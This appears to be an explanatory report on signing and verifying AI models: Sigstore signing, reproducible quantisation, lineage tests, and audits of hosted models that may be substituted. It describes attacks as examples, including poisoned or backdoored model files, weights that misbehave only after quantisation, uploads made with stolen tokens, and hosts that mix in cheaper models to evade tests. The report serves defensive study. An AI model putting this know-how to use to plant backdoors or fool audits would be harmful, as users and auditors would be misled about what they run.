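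| Sigstore identity | The signer's account name and login provider | The login provider and Sigstore |

Sigstore is a free service that lets people sign software by logging in to an account they already have. Anyone with an email address can use it, including someone who has tampered with a model, so a valid signature means little on its own. The OMS program therefore checks a Sigstore signature against the expected identity and login provider, which the user supplies. The provider matters because the same account name may belong to a different person at another provider.

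IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the signer users should expect when they check a Granite model's signature. It is safer to get that name from IBM's own website than from the download page, since anyone who replaced the model there could have edited the page too.

Red Hat demonstrates the check with a small Granite model. The tester signs the model's folder, verifies it successfully, deletes one configuration file and tries to verify it again. The second attempt fails with a signature mismatch, although all the weights are intact.

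### Managing a key or logging in

A developer with a long-lived private key has to keep it secret for years, replace it if it leaks, and get the matching public key to every user. Many people do this badly or not at all. The Python Package Index, the main collection of Python software, used to accept signatures made with such keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that few publishers provided these signatures and that users could not verify a significant portion of them. The index stopped accepting them in 2023.

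Signing through Sigstore doesn't require a long-lived key. The developer logs in, for instance through Google or Microsoft, and the developer's computer creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the new public key to the account. The computer signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, and deletes the private key. Users can still check the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

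The log serves roughly the same purpose for model signatures as Certificate Transparency does for websites. Developers check it for signatures they didn't make. Google also recommends the log because logging makes it hard to give a targeted user a different model from everyone else.

There is still a secret to steal, namely access to the account. The ten-minute limit is supposed to contain the damage, and until last month it could fail to. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, which the security company published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw in how Sigstore handled Ed25519, a common signature scheme. An Ed25519 signature on a message $M$ has two parts, $R$ and $S$, and it is valid if

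$$S \cdot B = R + H(R, A, M) \cdot A,$$

where $B$ is a fixed point on a curve, $A$ is the signer's public key and $H$ is a hash. The message appears only in the last term. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key, and with $A = 0$ that term disappears whatever the message is. One fixed signature then fits every file in the world. A timestamp on that signature from within the ten minutes fits them all too, so an attacker with a single stolen login token could have gone on signing as its owner indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day. The OMS library is built on one of the packages they repaired, so anyone checking Sigstore signatures on models should update it.

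Signing by logging in has usability problems too. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) analysed about 3,900 discussions of problems with five such systems. Many of the complaints concerned command-line tools, the rules about which identities to accept, and verification itself. These discussions come from people who persisted long enough to report a problem, so they can't show how many gave up. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because Sigstore spares developers from looking after a long-term signing key, but users still have to work out which name to expect.

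### Attacks on the supply chain, and a proposal

Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote their paper as a position paper for ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that open models pass through too many hands with too few checks, and that people have already exploited this. Their evidence mixes real attacks with researchers' demonstrations:

- Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest hub (a website where people share models). A thief could use such a token to upload a malicious model under its owner's name, and some owners control hundreds of models.
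- Researchers found more than a hundred models on Hugging Face that contained malware. Some file formats can run a program as soon as the user opens them.
- Attacks have targeted services that convert models from those formats to safer ones.
- Researchers uploaded a model designed to give false answers on selected topics.
- In October 2024, news reports said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model.

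Other uploaders simply picked account names that resemble those of well-known organisations.

They propose building Sigstore into the hubs. A publisher already logs in to upload a model, so the hub could confirm the publisher's identity to Sigstore and sign the upload automatically. The hub would check the signature and show the result, and users could repeat the check themselves. The paper responds to the objection that AI tools are changing too quickly for a standard by arguing that hubs can adopt signing without waiting for the training software to stabilize. It also addresses the objection that the overhead is too high, which the timings rebut quite convincingly.

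OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's hub, signed each model in the background under the uploader's identity, while publishers used the same upload tools as before.

If the hub automatically signs whatever arrives from a logged-in account, a thief with a leaked token gets a signature as well. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that, for ordinary software, a registry's signature shows only that the file matches what somebody uploaded. A hub that confirms identities could also sign in any publisher's name, and only someone watching the log would notice. Both risks are smaller if the developer signs the model on its own machines at the end of training, before the hub is involved, as CoSAI recommends. That takes more effort, though, and a hub's automatic signature still protects users against anyone who alters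 the file after the upload.

### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has attached an OMS signature to every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI. IBM signs its Granite models, and Red Hat signs the software packages it uses to distribute some of them.

Nobody seems to have counted how many public models carry an OMS signature. The available figures are for an older method, in which publishers on Hugging Face sign each change to their files with their own key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%), and only two verified organisations had any signed repositories. Two years later, Meiklejohn and colleagues put the share at under 2%. These figures are a poor guide to the next few years because automatic signing by a large hub could change them quickly.

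They do fit what happens elsewhere when signing is optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with two collections of ordinary software and one of container images (programs packed with everything they need to run). It found that requiring signatures increased their number, and providing dedicated tools improved their quality. Publishers who started signing usually continued. This suggests that the hubs' rules and tools matter more than appeals to developers' sense of responsibility.

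There is even less evidence on how many users verify anything. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which covers how companies load models onto their servers, reports that producers do sign their models but that enforcing the check at download is still manual. People often skip steps they have to remember. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) covers 2,114 trials in which AI assistants installed research software. The assistants opened a signature or similar evidence in 16 trials and verified it in none, and more expensive models did no better. The trials involved software packages, but there is no obvious reason why an assistant would be more careful with model weights.

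Linux distributions have signed their packages for decades, and the installer checks the signatures automatically, so users don't have to. Programs that load AI models could do this checking too if they came with a list of which identity may sign which model. Someone would have to maintain that list, and users would have to trust the maintainer.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature from the expected identity shows that whoever controlled that identity approved exactly these files, but the files may still be bad. Google says the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the infrastructure the developer used to train the model. If an intern corrupts the training run, or an outsider plants poisoned examples in the training data, the developer unknowingly signs a compromised model.

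Something similar happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, which publishes widely used image-recognition software. Nesbitt recounts that attackers published their first malicious releases through the project's own release process, with valid attestations (signed records of where each release came from). They uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations didn't protect anyone who installed the first batch, but investigators could later use them to tell the two routes apart.

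More detailed signed claims can narrow this gap. CoSAI distinguishes between claims about a file's hash, claims about how the developer made the model, and claims about properties such as test scores. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers also commit to their training data using a variant of the Merkle tree. A developer could later prove that a particular text was or wasn't in the committed data without revealing the rest. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the scheme doesn't show that the developer trained on the data it committed to.

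A signed claim can still be false, but the signature stops the developer from plausibly denying that it made the claim. CoSAI advises trusting the signing identity less once one of its claims turns out to be wrong. As with a publisher's reputation, this works only if someone eventually discovers that the claim was false.

Theft is harder to deal with, because a thief's signature looks just like the owner's. A developer that finds a false entry in the log can warn its users, but by then some may have been running the model for weeks. If the developer signs with a plain key and no log, it may never see the false signature.

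Hashes and signatures help a company that hosts a model check its own copy, but they offer its customers almost no assurance, because customers have no files to hash. A host can download Kimi K3, verify every file, publish the result and then answer requests with a smaller model.

People who run models on their own computers often use a quantised copy made by someone other than the developer, and its hashes don't match the developer's manifest. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one signs a clean file. A valid signature from a converter the user doesn't know is therefore no proof that the file was made from the model it is named after.

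## Tracing a converted, fine-tuned or renamed model to its source

A model's hashes also change when somebody fine-tunes it (trains it further, usually on a small set of examples) or merges it with another by averaging their weights, so the result, like a quantised copy, doesn't match the developer's manifest. Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name the model they started from, but they may leave it blank and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the hub's models named no parent.

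Whoever makes a copy can record each step so that others can repeat it. If there is no record, an outsider can compare the copy with possible ancestors and judge whether it descends from one of them.

### Recording a conversion so that others can repeat it

A conversion record is a signed statement that a program converted one file into another, with hashes of the input, the program and the output. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, has fields for all three hashes. A converter can still sign a false record, so the record is convincing only if an independent party can repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

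Liu and Tsai measured how often published information allows this. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models at home. None of the repositories included all the information a stranger would need to do this. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but only 19 model cards listed the version of the conversion program, and none listed the processor and compiler settings used.

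Those settings matter because of rounding. A chip can compute $a \cdot b + c$ in two steps, rounding after each, or in one fused step, rounding once. With three significant digits, take $a = b = 1.23$ and $c = -1.51$. The exact product is 1.5129. The two-step method rounds this to 1.51 before adding $c$, so the result is 0, while the fused step gives 0.0029. Quantisation stores each small block of weights as low-bit codes and a scale to multiply them by, and the program searches for the scale with the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a rounding difference like this can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored bytes.

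Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files that one converter had published across four repositories. The model cards gave enough information to reproduce one of them. They left out how many bits the converter had given each tensor (a table of weights) and whether the program used fused steps. With both details, Liu and Tsai reproduced every weight in seven of the eight files on ordinary PC processors. The eighth came from an older version of the program that adapted itself to the machine it was compiled on, and none of the six setups they tried reproduced it.

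The converter also has to publish its importance matrix, a file of measurements showing which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

A single compiler setting removed most of the differences between machines, at no measurable cost in quality, but llama.cpp had not made it the default by September 2026. It would be tempting to skip all this and accept any file that comes close to the rebuilt one, since honest rebuilds differed in only about 0.2% of weights. But Liu and Tsai made a few edits too small for their statistical checks to flag, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't help much either. If an attacker changes $m$ of $N$ blocks and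 a checker recomputes $k$, the chance of catching it is roughly

$$1 - e^{-km/N}.$$

With ten altered blocks in a million, recomputing 10,000 of them catches the attacker about one time in ten.

A quantised file can exactly match a rebuild from its source and still be malicious, because somebody can prepare 16-bit weights that behave well until a user quantises them. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than quantisation, because an outsider needs the training data as well as the settings, and small rounding differences would probably build up over thousands of training steps.

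### Faithful copies that do not work

Even a perfectly faithful conversion can be useless. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested all 305 files that met her criteria in 15 model lines of Ollama's official library, each at most 8 GB and from a model able to write code, plus 22 popular files from Hugging Face. She first tested each file on 15 easy programming tasks. If a file solved two or fewer while high-precision versions of the same model solved at least eight, she treated it as a suspect and tested it on all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a standard benchmark.

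Seven of the 305 official files (2.3%) were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven stored small models, of at most four billion weights, at roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. Of the 48 library files of that kind, 14.6% failed, though Patodiya chose this group after seeing the results. The files gave no error message. One produced a polite introduction and the first lines of a function, but no working code.

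She rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' weights, and all five matched Ollama's files tensor for tensor. Nobody had corrupted them. The converter had left out the importance matrix, and for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding one made a large difference:

| Version | Tasks solved by Ollama's file | Tasks solved by calibrated versions |
|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 0 of 164 | 106–113 |
| q3_K_S | 0 of 164 | 13–30 |
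| q3_K_M | 0 of 164 | 76–89 |
| q3_K_L | 0 of 164 | 80–86 |

Ollama's 4-bit version of the same model solved 132. The uncalibrated recipe also produced a working version of a smaller model in the same family, with 1.5 billion weights, so knowing the recipe isn't enough to predict which files will fail.

An earlier version of the study blamed defective conversions because Patodiya had compared Ollama's files with calibrated files from another converter. She corrected this after rebuilding the files with the matching recipe. The mistake is easy to make when nobody publishes the recipe, and it amounts to a false accusation. Her figures cover only Python programming and one library, and they probably undercount, since no version stands out as suspect when all of a model's versions score badly. Such problems are not limited to quantised files. *Bolo* (2026) tried popular Hugging Face models with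 the standard code from the hub's documentation and found that many did not run at all.

### Comparing weights

When there is no record, a lineage test can look for traces of the parent in the weights. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights. A common measure is the cosine between two lists of weights $a$ and $b$:

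$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Suppose three weights of the original model are 2, −1 and 3. A fine-tuned model with weights 2.1, −0.9 and 3 has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. An unrelated model with weights 1, 5 and 1 has a cosine similarity of 0 with it.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, applies this idea without downloading the whole model:

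1. It reads the index at the start of each file, then fetches 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix it samples. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so models of the same shape get sampled in the same places. For a model with 7 billion weights this takes 100 to 300 MB instead of 15 GB.
2. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. Besides the cosine, it uses three other measures, including how widely the weights spread in each layer.
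3. It combines the four measures into a probability. If it can't compute a measure, it fills in the average for unrelated models.
4. It reports a match at 90% or more and declines to decide between 50% and 90%.

The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose makers had documented it. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. If those comparisons were independent, this result would be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8%, but they weren't fully independent because the same few models appear in many of them. A quantised copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

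The sampling also works on merges, because a sample from a weighted average of models is the same weighted average of their samples. For one merge whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool needs a list of candidate parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but ruins a weight-by-weight comparison. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by multiplying the matrix that leads into a layer's internal units, $W_{in}$, by the one that leads out, $W_{out}$. If $P$ is the reordering, then

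$$(W_{out}P^{T})(P\,W_{in}) = W_{out}W_{in},$$

so the product stays the same. They subtract a component that all trained models of this type share and compare what is left. In a test with small language models, the score separated all 21 related pairs from all 24 unrelated ones. The method requires two models with the same number and width of layers.

Neither test detects distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model shares no weights with its teacher, so it isn't a descendant by this definition, although the teacher's owner may disagree.

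### Comparing answers

If the suspect model is available only over an API, the tester has to work from its replies. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to which the source model gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and which unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. The tester puts these questions to the suspect, again in every order, and counts how often it gives the source's wrong answer. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy descends from which.

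In one example with 40 selected questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its parent on 39, and an unrelated model agreed on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the counts were much closer, at 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

A match on this test justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Suppose a hub screens 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from a particular source. The test would find about 88 of them but also flag 99 unrelated models, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody is altering the tested model's answers to evade detection. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe an earlier method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. It checks whether two models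 predict the same next token more often than a set of control models do. It found 80 to 90% of the related pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related. Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may agree by coincidence.

Similarity between two models doesn't show which came first. A model assigns higher probability to examples it was trained on, and its descendants inherit this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to infer a model's parent. Given the training examples, the method found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in most of the tests. Few outsiders will have those examples. A dated entry in a transparency log would often be simpler evidence of who published first.

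### Disputes over a model's origin

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous account called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It had measured the spread of attention weights in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. It also pointed to a Qwen team copyright notice left in Huawei's code (TMTPost, 2025). Huawei's lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

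That reply could account for the copyright notice, since a team can reuse published code and still train its own weights. The correlation is harder to dismiss. HonestAGI reported correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models and above 0.9 for derived ones, but the calculation uses one number per layer, so only a few dozen points. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party was able to repeat the calculations, and the question remains open. Checking worked better in September 2024, when volunteers compared the weights of Reflection-70B, a model marketed as a breakthrough, and found that its maker's claims didn't hold up.

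In 2026 the programming-tool company Cursor released Composer 2. *“这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* (硬核半导, 2026), from a Chinese tech outlet, called the model self-developed but reported that developers soon traced it to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) also describes it as built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor does not appear to dispute the link, since it told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that other prominent American developers also build on Chinese models. Customers have a practical reason to want to know which model theirs was built on. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that attack prompts designed on a parent model work better against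 its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models do.

Some models come with no claim about their source. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an unnamed provider offered a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and kept every prompt. Euronews' *Ox Alpha* (2026) called it a model no one would admit to making. Outsiders couldn't inspect its weights. They could try a test like Stemma, but building the questions requires the internal scores of each candidate source, which rules out most closed models.

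### Who could vouch for a copy

The original developer is the best source for copies it makes. Qwen's low-bit files for the 3B model solved 102 and 125 of Patodiya's 164 tasks, and Qwen offered only two of the four low-bit versions that Ollama did. But a developer has little reason to inspect thousands of copies made by others, and it is one of the parties in a dispute over copying.

Only the converter knows exactly how a model was converted, so the converter has to write and sign the record. Users need to check that the converter is honest, so somebody else should repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders publish their results in a transparency log, which would spare users the work. This may be easier than it sounds, because the 198 popular repositories came from just 61 publishers.

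A hub is in the best position to run the checks because it often holds both the copy and the original. Patodiya's 15 tasks took a median of 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card. A modelDNA scan takes about two minutes, so scanning all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would take 100 machines roughly 40 days. That looks feasible for a large hub, although modelDNA can't yet read every format.

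Hubs that make their own conversions also need outside checks. The five broken files that Patodiya rebuilt stayed in Ollama's library, unchanged and without a warning, from August to October 2026. The most credible evidence for a quantised file is therefore a record signed by whoever converted it, together with a matching rebuild by someone with no stake in the result. For a fine-tuned model, a hub can usually give only a probability that it came from a particular source, and should publish the test's error rate alongside it.

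## Testing a hosted model from the outside

A customer of a hosted model has only its replies, so a test from the outside has to judge whether they look like the ones the named model would have given. Statisticians express this as a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until the data make it implausible:

$$H_0:\quad P_{host}(y|x) = P_{ref}(y|x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

Cai and colleagues essentially define a host as honest if its replies follow the distribution $P_{ref}$, which comes from a trusted copy of the model with the same settings. The tester collects replies from the host, measures how far they are from this reference, and rejects the hypothesis that the host is honest if chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

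A test can wrongly flag an honest host, and testers commonly accept a false-positive rate of 5%. It can also miss a dishonest host, and the share of dishonest hosts it catches is called its power. A test whose power equals its false-positive rate is worthless, because it flags dishonest hosts no more often than honest ones. Even when a test correctly flags a host, it shows only that something differs, which could be the weights, the temperature, a system prompt or a bug.

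The available methods differ mainly in what they need from the host and what they use as a reference:

| Method | What the tester collects | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | A few replies | The name on the label |
| Benchmark | Answers to standard questions | Scores of the genuine model |
| Text classifier | Many longer replies | Thousands of texts from each candidate |
| Model Equality Testing | Several replies to each prompt | Replies from a trusted copy |
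| Rank-based uniformity test | One reply to each of 100 prompts | A trusted copy on the tester's own machine |
| Single-word fingerprint | A hundred or more one-word replies | One-word replies from a trusted service |
| Log probabilities | Replies with the model's probability for each token | A trusted copy that also gives probabilities |

### Names, scores and writing style

The obvious test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models, which gave a family name and a developer but answered direct questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A smaller or quantised model from the same family would therefore pass. A host can also use a system prompt to tell the model to give another name, which usually worked in their tests.

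Benchmark scores are poor evidence of a model's identity, although they measure something customers care about. In the same experiments, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a harder science test, the 8-bit version scored higher. If a host doesn't disclose its temperature setting, that setting could also explain a low score from the genuine model.

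Text classifiers can be very good at telling unrelated models apart by their style. In one earlier experiment, they distinguished among five chat models with 97% accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit quantised versions, using 10,000 samples of each. Every classifier scored between 48% and 52%, no better than chance. This failure matters because quantisation is the cheapest substitution for a host to make and probably the easiest to excuse.

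### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking a hosted model as a standard two-sample problem. The tester draws replies from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The paper compares candidate tests on a million replies from five models, including quantised versions.

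Later studies mostly use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a function $k$ that scores how similar two replies are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the trusted copy (distribution $P$), and $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the host (distribution $Q$), then

$$MMD^2(P,Q) = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)].$$

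The formula compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between them. Suppose the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", and $k$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The genuine model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the host's model 50% of the time. Two genuine replies match with probability 0.68, two of the host's replies match with probability 0.5, and a genuine reply matches one of the host's with probability 0.5. The result is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both models answered "yes" 80% of the time, the result would be zero.

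Real samples almost never give a gap of exactly zero, even when the models match, so the tester needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. They pool the two sets, split the pool at random into two new sets, and recompute the gap, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a gap as large as the real one, the host fails the test.

Gao and colleagues used their test on 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 differed from the developer's published weights. The test is worse at detecting subtle changes. Cai and colleagues found that it detected a fully quantised version less than 20% of the time for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It did better on two models with 70 billion weights, but only when most of the answers came from the quantised version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the detection rate fell to about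 5%, the same as the test's false-positive rate.

The formula explains why mixing works so well for the host. If a share $q$ of answers comes from the substitute, the host's distribution becomes $(1-q)P + qQ$, and the measure shrinks to

$$MMD^2(P,(1-q)P+qQ) = q^2\, MMD^2(P,Q).$$

At $q = 0.2$, only 4% of the original signal remains, but the host keeps a fifth of its savings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixing more directly. It tests for any difference and also estimates the share of answers that came from another model. Its benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families.

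### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Sending the same prompt again and again looks odd, and a host might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, avoid this by sending each prompt to the host only once. The repetition happens on the tester's own machine:

1. The tester picks 100 prompts from real conversations, gets one reply to each from the host, and generates 100 replies to each with a trusted copy.
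2. The trusted copy scores every reply. At each position it orders all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the places that the reply's tokens occupy in that order.
3. For each prompt, the tester works out where the host's score falls among the 100 reference scores.
4. If the host runs the genuine model, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester checks whether they are.

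Suppose that on one prompt the host's score is higher than $a$ of the $m$ reference scores and equal to $t$ of them. With $u$ as a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, the position is

$$r = \frac{a + u\,t}{m}.$$

If a host's reply scores above 62 of the 100 reference replies and ties with four, it gets a position between 0.62 and 0.66. One position is not informative, but if a hundred positions cluster near 1, the host's replies repeatedly use words to which the genuine model assigns low probability.

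The evenness check, called the Cramér–von Mises test, sorts the $n$ positions from lowest ($r_1$) to highest ($r_n$). It adds up their squared distances from perfectly even spacing, plus a small constant:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - e_k\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_k = \frac{k - 0.5}{n}.$$

Four positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02. Positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

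Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a quantised version, and averaged each test's power over that range. A score near 0.05 means the test was useless:

| Model and substitute | Rank-based test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
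| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test is clearly better at 4 bits for two of the three models, but neither test is much use at 8 bits. Both detect cruder changes easily, and the rank-based test scored at least 0.86 against hidden system prompts designed to switch off a model's safety training.

On real hosts, the rank-based test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged the same model on a different type of chip in 9% of trials, so hardware alone doesn't explain the result. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the discrepancy test flagged the model every time and the rank-based test 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues traced this difference to a missing space at the start of each reply, which a tester could have mistaken for evidence of a substituted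 model. Once they put the space back, the discrepancy test's rate fell to 21%.

The method works only for open-weight models, because the tester has to run the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a host that knows how the method works.

### Fingerprints from single words

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and GPT-4o had several common answers. Bruckner posed ten such tasks, including picking numbers, letters, colours, animals and cities and flipping a coin, in four languages, usually 30 times each. The 40 distributions of answers form a model's fingerprint. Collecting the fingerprints of all 165 models cost \$34.44.

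To compare two distributions $p$ and $q$, Bruckner takes their average $m = (p+q)/2$ and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JSD(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{m(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)}.$$

The distance between two answer distributions runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 on a task and another answers 42 and 37 equally often, their distance on that task is 0.31. The overall distance between two models is the average across all tasks and languages.

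The reference can be the developer's own API, so the method also works for closed models. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine claims and accepted the same share of false ones. With only eight of the 40 distributions, or about 120 one-word replies, the error rate rose to 10.6%. An audit of that size costs a few cents at most.

Those error rates are somewhat optimistic, because Bruckner's genuine cases compared two halves of one model's replies, collected in the same way. Verification was noticeably less accurate when the reference came from a different host. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's replies, 0.23 between the same model at two hosts, and 0.46 between different models. Of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Updated weights,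 authorised quantisation and caching could all cause such differences, and Bruckner treats the results as statistical deviations, not accusations of fraud.

The census also found a possible renamed model. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen model, about the usual distance between two samples of the same model. That is a good reason to ask Writer where the model came from, but comparing one-word answers alone can't settle it.

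Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, including some flagship models, and did not test whether rewording the prompts changes the fingerprint. *DistDNA* (2026) uses longer replies and correctly identified 208 of 212 samples from 106 API services. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to list 294 integers between 1 and 355 and identified the right model 92.7% of the time from a single list and 97.1% from four. Both results come from choosing among models already in the collection, so an unlisted model would be identified as the nearest known one.

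### Log probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token it wrote. This is much richer evidence than the text alone. Two models may both continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if one gives it a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.91, a tester can see the difference in one reply. Chauvin and colleagues used this kind of data to track changes at endpoints.

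The tester needs a trusted copy that also reports probabilities, which for a closed model means the developer's API at best. Rounding noise shifts the probabilities slightly even when the weights are identical, and Cai and colleagues conclude that this noise makes the method fail in production, at least for subtle substitutions. A host can also stop returning the probabilities. Overall, they consider software-only tests "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend trusted hardware instead.

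### An audit of unofficial services

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about substitution in practice. It studies "shadow APIs", its term for services that resell access to leading models using their own credentials, don't publish where they send requests, and serve regions the developers exclude. The term doesn't cover routers that disclose their hosts, such as OpenRouter.

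Among papers from two major 2024 conferences, 92 projects used language model APIs, and 21 of those relied on at least one shadow service. Tracing those services' addresses through public code led to 17 services and 187 research papers, 116 of which peer-reviewed venues had accepted. Individuals with no verifiable identity, who have little reputation to lose, ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had shut down by the time of writing.

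Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025. They ran benchmarks and safety tests, then two identity checks, Model Equality Testing and LLMmap. LLMmap is a program that sends carefully designed questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models.

LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one named. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and two services answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with something that resembled its cheaper chat model. Model Equality Testing rejected 40 of 66 combinations of service, model and benchmark.

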